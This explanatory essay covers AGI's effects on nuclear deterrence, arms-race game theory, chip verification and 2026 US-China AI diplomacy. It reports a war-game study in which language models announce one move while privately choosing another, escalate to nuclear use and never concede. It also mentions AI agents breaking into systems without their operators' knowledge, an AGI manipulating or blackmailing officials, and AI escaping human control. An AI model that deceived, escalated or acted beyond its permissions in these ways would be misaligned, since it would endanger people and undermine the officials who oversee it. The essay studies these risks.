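AGI could make nuclear war more likely by convincing leaders that their weapons might not survive a surprise attack. AGI probably couldn't make such an attack safe for the attacker, at least against a country with a large, well-hidden arsenal. But a government that wrongly believes it is about to lose its deterrent might still put its forces on high alert, let more officers order a launch, or fire first.

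### Why some weapons have to survive

A country has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. When two rivals both have this capability, neither gains much by striking first. If one of them lacked it, the other might be able to strike without being punished, so in a crisis each would have a reason to attack before the other did. The United States and Russia therefore divide their weapons among submarines, land-based missiles and bombers, which an attacker would have to destroy in different ways at the same time.

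James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND volume that nuclear weapons transformed war by letting a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and that AGI won't change this. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it. Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the result. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

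If Fearon is right, an AGI that made the American economy many times larger than China's wouldn't let Washington dictate to Beijing on matters China considered vital. To gain that power, the United States would have to destroy almost all of China's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept them in flight.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are less confident that deterrence would hold. They worry that swarms of autonomous weapons could knock out a country's command centres or nuclear weapons before it could respond. AI-assisted intelligence could reveal where the nuclear weapons are, and armed forces that relied on AI for decisions might escalate by mistake. They think a race to AGI would make these risks worse, because rivals would be more hostile and have less time to negotiate.

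### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to locate every missile submarine at sea and every missile truck on land, track them until its own weapons arrived, and destroy them before their crews received an order to fire.

AGI could help an attacker by combining faint clues from satellites, underwater microphones and intercepted messages. But it can only analyse signals that sensors record, and seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so somebody would still have to build and place huge numbers of sensors in the oceans. On land, the targets can move before a missile arrives. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and in that time a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could go 20 kilometres in any direction. The attacker would have to search an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres, or keep watching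 the truck and steer the missile in flight.

The attacker would also have to be almost certain of destroying each launcher. If the chance of destroying each of *n* launchers is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Less than 0.01% |
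| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would probably still miss at least one. A surviving submarine could carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

These figures understate the risk if the launchers share a weakness. Suppose every submarine of one class makes the same faint sound, and an AGI learns to recognise it. The attacker might then find all of them or none, so a method with a 95% chance of working would have close to a 95% chance of finding the whole fleet. A country can protect itself against this by relying on several kinds of weapon, which are unlikely to share a flaw.

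Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse the attack. An AGI might estimate the chance of success, but its estimate would depend on thousands of untested steps, and a president would have no way to check it. The defender could also use decoys and move its launchers at random to make them harder to find. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could even keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, out of reach of enemy navies.

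His argument is strongest for countries with large, varied arsenals. A state with ten launchers, all of one type, is much more vulnerable to better surveillance. It could still deter most attackers, because few leaders would accept even a one-in-ten chance of losing a major city.

### Missile defence

A perfect missile shield would end a rival's second-strike capability even if all the rival's weapons survived. The shield would have to detect each missile, tell warheads from decoys, and hit every warhead within minutes. AGI might improve tracking and interceptor design, but factories would still have to produce interceptors in large numbers. A defence that stopped 95% of 200 warheads would let ten through.

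The attacker can also build weapons that evade a shield. Fearon points to hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, weapons that travel partway around the Earth in orbit, and large numbers of decoys. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences. If a shield stopped every missile, a nuclear state could try to smuggle a bomb into its enemy's territory, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

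Fearon considers disarming strikes and missile defence separately, but a government could combine them. If a rival had 200 warheads, a first strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave ten, and a missile defence that stopped 90% of those would let one through. Losing one city would still be a catastrophe, but a leader who already expected a nuclear war might prefer it to losing dozens. This is why even an imperfect missile defence can alarm a rival.

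### Attacks on command systems

Instead of destroying the weapons, an attacker might stop the order to fire from reaching them. It would have to get into many separate military networks undetected and disable them all at about the same time. The damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers repaired the networks.

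The main countermeasure is to keep nuclear command systems physically disconnected from other networks. Nuclear states already do this to some extent, and Fearon thinks they should do it more rigorously. For messages that have to travel by radio, he suggests strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. A country can also give orders in advance. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, so cutting communications with London wouldn't guarantee that the submarines held their fire.

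A system disconnected from the internet can still be compromised through the people who work on it. The Stuxnet worm reached Iranian machines that weren't connected to the internet, probably on USB drives. Fearon also considers an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in the chain of command, and admits that he doesn't know what anyone could do about that.

A cyberattack could also start a nuclear crisis by accident. Some radars, satellites and command posts serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attack on them during a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear strike, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026). AI agents could make such an attack harder to interpret. If an American company's agents entered a Chinese command network without the company's knowledge, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington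 might sincerely deny responsibility, but Beijing would have little reason to believe it.

Fearon sees one possible benefit in the fear of hacking. If every army suspects that hackers are inside its systems, it may hesitate to start any complicated operation, which would make conventional attacks less tempting. But the same suspicion could make a nuclear state doubt its ability to retaliate and so become quicker to use its weapons.

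### Less time to decide

AI could give leaders more time to decide by analysing warnings sooner, since it doesn't make missiles fly faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that well-trained systems might make some decisions more reliable. But armed forces might use the time they save to act sooner. The Federation of American Scientists expects faster analysis to create pressure for faster responses, leaving less time to check a warning, consult other officials or call the other side.

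In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. An officer in his position today might find it harder to disagree with a system that was usually correct and had already explained away his doubts. Researchers call this tendency to defer to machines "automation bias". Some people make the opposite mistake and ignore a good system after seeing it fail once, so telling officers to be sceptical wouldn't be enough.

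A government that feared losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war might automate retaliation. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same volume as Fearon, describes automated retaliation as the ultimate way to make a threat credible, since nobody could lose their nerve. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, meant to allow retaliation if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership failed. It reportedly still relied on officers in a bunker to launch.

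To automate retaliation safely, a country would need sensors that never mistook an accident, a hack or a natural event for a nuclear attack, and it couldn't test them against a real one. Submarines that can survive a first strike are a better option, because their crews can wait to respond until they know what has happened.

### Why a mistaken fear can be enough

Fearon mostly asks whether a country with AGI could reliably disarm a rival, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether AI could make nuclear war more likely, so both can be right. Fearon thinks a planned surprise attack is unlikely, but accepts that in an intense crisis each side might consider attacking because it feared the other would go first.

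Suppose, for example, that a leader expects a loss of 100 if the enemy strikes first and a loss of 80 from retaliation if she does. If waiting brings no loss unless the enemy attacks, she should wait as long as she thinks the chance of an attack is below 80%. If she comes to believe that AGI would let her destroy more of the enemy's weapons, reducing her loss from retaliation to 30, she would strike if she thought the chance of an attack was above 30%. The enemy's leader, knowing this, has more reason to fear an attack and strike first himself.

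As with preventive attacks on AI projects, leaders' beliefs matter more than the AGI's actual abilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the mere impression that a rival can find a country's weapons might undermine deterrence. Mueller, whose chapter is mainly about deterring attacks on AI projects, advises the United States not to oversell AGI's military potential while it leads the race and China feels insecure. He also doubts that the government can control the message, because AI companies have a strong incentive to make their products sound revolutionary.

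Still, Mueller thinks major wars between great powers will remain the easiest to deter, because the losses they would bring are so clear. He adds that strong historical evidence shows wars don't start by accident. But much of that evidence comes from wars that leaders had days or weeks to reconsider, so it is less useful for judging what would happen if a false warning left a president only a few minutes to decide.

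Countermeasures also take time. AGI might improve surveillance within months, while a new missile submarine takes years to build. A worried government could move its existing weapons out of their bases much sooner, but its rival might think it was preparing to attack. Some of the measures Fearon lists would also be dangerous. If American police found a smuggled Chinese bomb in Los Angeles, the discovery could start the war the bomb was supposed to deter. Fearon acknowledges that restoring deterrence could involve a risky and expensive arms race.

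### Would faster progress help?

In the Perry World House and RAND volume, Kreps argues for faster development because it would shorten the long period before AGI. She considers this the most dangerous time, when governments can't tell what their rivals have. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

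She also thinks AGI itself could help leaders understand each other. Before imposing a blockade, for example, a government could use an AGI to forecast how the other side would interpret it and what might happen next. Rivals could build separate systems but agree to test them on the same scenarios and report the results in the same format. Even if they disagreed about the blockade, they might then agree about which responses would lead to war.

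This depends on governments being fairly open. Kreps assumes that they can see how much computing power their rivals use and how well those rivals' models perform on tests. She accepts that a country hoping for a temporary advantage might hide both. A government might also dismiss a rival's forecast as manipulation.

Her history also supports a different explanation. Relations became safer after 1962 partly because the superpowers understood each other better, but also because both built forces that could survive a first strike. The disagreement over GPT-6 Astra suggests that speed may not end the ambiguity either.

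Another contributor to the volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, thinks speed is itself dangerous. He points out that in 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. A nuclear command would need much more thorough testing. Faster progress might therefore make it clearer who has AGI but less clear whether it works.

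### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, studied how AI models behave when they play the leaders of two nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself.

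On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose an actual one, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

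| Model | Games in which it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of the games, but this figure doesn't measure how often they used the weapons. All-out war was rare. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice, and Gemini chose it deliberately once.

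GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold every time when a game had a deadline, but only 17% of the time when it didn't. It lost every game without a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign on the last turn, when its opponent had come to expect restraint. No model in any game chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. An adviser that never chose concessions would have served President Kennedy badly in 1962, when he helped to end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

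Payne's study follows simpler experiments. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several earlier language models tended to escalate simulated conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models in that comparison were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

All of this is weak evidence about what a real government would do. The models were playing a game that somebody had to win, and nobody would die if they used nuclear weapons. Payne gave one of the two countries a leader with a high tolerance for risk, which may have encouraged bold play. He also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. With so few games, one or two unusual ones could noticeably change the percentages.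 All three companies have since released more capable models. A real president would also have advisers, allies and officers who could object.

The experiments are more useful as a warning about testing. Officials who tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have concluded that it was cautious. If they had then relied on it in a crisis with a deadline, it might have recommended using nuclear weapons when they had the least time to question that advice.

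### Promises to keep people in control

Several governments have promised that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use these weapons. The next month, Congress made it US policy that AI shouldn't weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

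These commitments are easy to support because no leader wants to give up the power to decide, but they are hard to verify. An inspector could see an officer at a console but not how much of the decision the software had already determined. The agreement between Biden and Xi didn't include Russia, and as a political statement it doesn't bind later presidents.

The Federation of American Scientists says that a human in the loop is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people under pressure may approve whatever the system recommends. It wants independent reviews and records of what AI systems do when used near nuclear forces, and tests of how people behave when working with those systems. It also wants the United States, Russia and China to agree on what they mean by strategic stability.

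The American policy of 2022 covers both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the information that reaches the president, while the 2024 agreement with China covers only the decision. A government could therefore keep to the agreement and still let an AI system choose which warnings its leader sees.

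## Could rival governments agree on limits and make their own developers comply?

Rival governments could probably agree to warn each other about AI accidents, and the United States and China have started to do so. Limits on building AGI would be much harder to agree on, because each government would have to enforce them on its own companies and convince the other that it had. China could stop a developer more easily than the United States could, but would have more trouble proving it.

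### Promises abroad and laws at home

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but even that depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both countries first need rules requiring major developers to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree which incidents to pass on, and hire technical staff to handle them. Without reporting rules, Washington could warn Beijing only about what companies chose to disclose.

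Limiting what companies build would require more legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties create no enforceable domestic law until Congress passes a statute to carry them out. No current statute clearly lets officials forbid a training run on the grounds that the model might be too capable.

Congress has made private companies comply with an arms control treaty before. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1998 law gave international inspectors access to private American chemical plants, with a warrant if the owner refused. But the president can turn them away on national security grounds, and inspectors can't take samples abroad for analysis. Similar exceptions in an AI agreement would protect American secrets, but China would want them too.

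### Why each side may keep racing

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reduce the race to one choice. Two countries each decide whether to develop AGI cautiously or speed up by neglecting safety. The first to build it gains *A* and the other gains *B*. If either speeds up, both pay a cost *c*, which represents dangers such as war or losing control of the system. A cautious country facing a faster rival has a chance *x*, below one half, of finishing first. Speeding up against a cautious rival pays if

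(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so the left-hand side is 16. The table gives a country's expected result for two values of *c*.

| Choices | *c* = 10 | *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 |
| It speeds up alone | 66 | 51 |
| Only its rival speeds up | 34 | 19 |
| Both speed up | 50 | 35 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by speeding up, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both were cautious. When the cost is 25, neither would want to break an agreement to be cautious, because it would get 51 instead of 60. But each would still speed up if it expected the other to, so an agreement would depend on good information about the rival.

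Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race in which AGI has a chance *h* of arriving in each round, and less advanced AI brings some return in the meantime. Let *C* be a country's return per round when both are cautious, and *F* its return when it speeds up alone. If each country has to stick to one policy, mutual caution lasts when

*h* / (1 − *h*) × [(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

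In the example with a cost of 10, the bracketed term is 6. Caution then has to return about 0.7 more per round than speeding up if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 6 more if the chance is 50%. So when racing is tempting, an agreement becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a gloomier result. In its basic model, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the competition worse, and so do repeated rounds. Repetition usually encourages cooperation because cheats can be punished later, but a country that had won decisively might never face punishment. Root does find that shared risks that build up over time could make cooperation possible.

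In both models, the United States and China are each a single player. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, which is a big assumption given that the Pentagon couldn't get Anthropic to drop two contract terms.

### Would a worse disaster slow the race?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that countries racing to AGI wouldn't become more careful as the possible disaster gets worse, and compares the race with nuclear deterrence.

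Suppose a country is considering a nuclear first strike. The attack costs *I* and succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker *D*. If the country waits, deterrence holds and it loses nothing. Attacking therefore makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *p*) × *D*) / *p*

Worse retaliation makes an attack less attractive. With *I* = 5 and *p* = 0.9, the prize has to exceed about 17 when *D* is 100, and about 117 when *D* is 1,000.

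In the AGI race, *V* is the prize for deploying a safe system first, *I* is the cost of deploying, *p* is the chance that the system is safe, and *D* is what each country loses if it isn't. A country that deploys first can expect *p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *D* − *I*. If it waits, its rival deploys, and it can expect −(1 − *p*) × *D*. The expected loss from an unsafe system is the same either way, so the country deploys whenever *V* exceeds *I* / *p*.

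| Cost of disaster (*D*) | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 117 | 5.6 |

If the prize is 50 and *D* is 1,000, a country that deploys first expects to lose 60. It deploys anyway, because it expects to lose 100 if its rival goes first. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which countries deploy despite expecting a loss, and this range widens as *D* rises.

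The result depends mainly on what each country expects to happen if it waits. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy AGI anyway, while the nuclear example assumes that the enemy will hold its fire. A leader who was certain of a nuclear attack would have little reason to wait either. If both countries held back from AGI, neither would face these losses, so an agreement they could trust would be valuable. Tan points out that Abraham and colleagues model the period before a race begins, when restraint is still an option. Tan's own model starts once the race is under way.

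Another assumption is that the loser gets nothing. If the loser received a share *S* of the prize, the winner would deploy only if the prize exceeded *I* / ((1 − 2*S*) × *p*). Sharing can therefore make waiting attractive. But to prevent deployments that would leave the two countries worse off overall, the loser would have to receive 40% of the prize when *D* is 100 and about 49% when it is 1,000. A government would have to promise its rival almost half the gains from AGI and keep that promise after winning.

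A penalty that only the deploying side pays also changes the result, because it doesn't cancel out. In the example, a penalty of 200 for an unsafe system would raise the threshold from 5.6 to about 28. Tan suggests making developers put down a deposit, which they lose if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Governments could impose this on their own companies. The ideal penalty is twice *D*. Nobody could pay that for a global catastrophe, so deposits suit accidents that most people would survive.

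Finally, the basic model assumes that the two countries' systems are equally safe. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. If *D* is 100, going first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 10, which is more than the cost of deployment. It would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, and greater fear of disaster would make it hurry more. Exchanging test results could reduce this pressure if they convinced each side that the other was careful, but bad results would increase it.

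### What can Beijing order?

The Chinese government has more ways than the American one to influence a developer from inside. The Communist Party expects any company with at least three party members to have a party branch, which can pass on instructions and report what the company is doing. State investors also hold small stakes that carry unusual influence. In 2021, one bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and chose one of its three directors.

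China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Chinese officials who wanted a model's weights would therefore have a stronger legal position than the Pentagon. Because developers must register public AI services, regulators can also delay a product without going to court.

Beijing can also act quickly. In November 2020, regulators halted the roughly $37 billion stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant accepted the decision, and a Chinese AI company ordered to stop training would probably put up as little public resistance.

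But officials can only stop projects they know about. The 2023 rules on generative AI exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a developer could train a much stronger model for internal use without registering it. Members of the party branch might find out, but they also work for the company and may want the project to succeed.

Local governments may protect companies that bring investment, and even China has failed to stop one kind of computing with a national ban. It banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, but the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that by January 2022 the country again had about a fifth of the world's Bitcoin computing power. Miners can spread their machines over many small sites, which would be harder for someone training a frontier model.

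The Chinese government can't produce a good model just by giving orders. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that the company returned to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems. Punishing companies is also expensive. The crackdown on technology firms after the Ant decision frightened investors, and Beijing later eased it. In February 2025, Xi Jinping included Ant's founder, Jack Ma, in a meeting with business leaders.

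An American government that ordered a pause would probably face lawsuits, and might lose them. But court filings, journalists and company disclosures would make it hard for the government to secretly let a favoured developer continue. Chinese officials could publicly order a developer to stop and privately tell it to continue, and outsiders would struggle to find out. China would therefore need to accept more inspection to make its promise as believable as America's.

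### Checking the chips

An inspection agreement would probably begin with chips, because counting them is much easier than measuring capabilities. Each government would declare its large data centres and account for the advanced chips its companies had made or bought. Inspectors would visit the data centres and compare the number of chips at each with the electricity it used.

They would also have to find out what the chips were doing. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally save a record of the model held in their memory. Developers would keep a full account of each training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to check that the account matched the chips' records.

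Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a developer used 5% of the chips in a data centre for a forbidden run, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But this works only if the chips' records are genuine, and it can't detect chips in a data centre the developer hasn't declared. It can also be hard to distinguish training from ordinary use, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt tasks and learn from the results.

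Tan expects verification to help most while both countries are far from AGI. A government that knew its rival couldn't deploy soon could spend longer on safety without fear of losing. But late in the race, a country that learned its rival was about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a share of the prize for the loser.

### Alternatives to threats

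Governments could discourage a dangerous race through agreements as well as through the sabotage threatened under MAIM. They could agree, for example, to keep people in charge of AI research while letting their companies go on selling AI services. That would limit the risk of an intelligence explosion without asking either country to give up the technology. But each would also want assurance about how the other would use its systems, since even slow progress might eventually give one country a large military advantage.

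Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States prepare for the transition whatever its rivals do. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy aims to avoid a strategic disaster and keep as many options as possible open for American leaders once advanced AI arrives, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Washington could begin without Chinese consent or new limits on what developers build. In Tan's terms, resilience would also make coming second less damaging, which should reduce the pressure to deploy early. But resilience would offer much less protection against a system that escaped human control.

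Governments could also build AGI together. Forethought favours a project controlled by several democracies and has examined Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964, as a precedent. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5%. A similar arrangement for AGI would let Washington lead but not make the most important decisions alone. The members would also have to restrict their own private developers, or the project's researchers could leave to build a competing system.

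China would still be outside such a project, and might see it as a stronger opponent. A project that included China would do more to end the race. The United States, China and Russia are already partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, so rivals can develop advanced technology together. But ITER is years behind schedule, and its members don't expect whoever builds the first working reactor to dominate the others. Governments that expected AGI to give its owner such power would find it much harder to wait for a slow joint project.

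### The diplomacy of 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having companies coordinate the pace of progress, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

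Companies can voluntarily let evaluators in, but competitors that agree to delay their products may be breaking antitrust law, so they would probably want the government's approval. Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios. The voluntary White House accord later that month included outside auditors but no agreement to slow down.

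Talks with China went ahead despite Trump's opposition to a slowdown. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session was part of the September trade negotiations. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the incident channel. China's State Council called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. The different names do little harm while the two sides are only talking, but they would matter in a treaty.

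In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing methods could help with the problem Tan describes, that each side trusts only its own safety work, but it wouldn't require either government to delay a model that failed its tests.

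Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The commitment he described is broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a less specific Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

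TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They would also have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement to require.

Under the September announcement, another exchange on AI was due by November. Reports of the Shenzhen meeting describe the presidents' conversation but no separate session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

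Neither side has offered to limit how capable its models become. Bessent said American developers needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" in Shenzhen. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations currently allow. He told a panel, VOA reported, that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.
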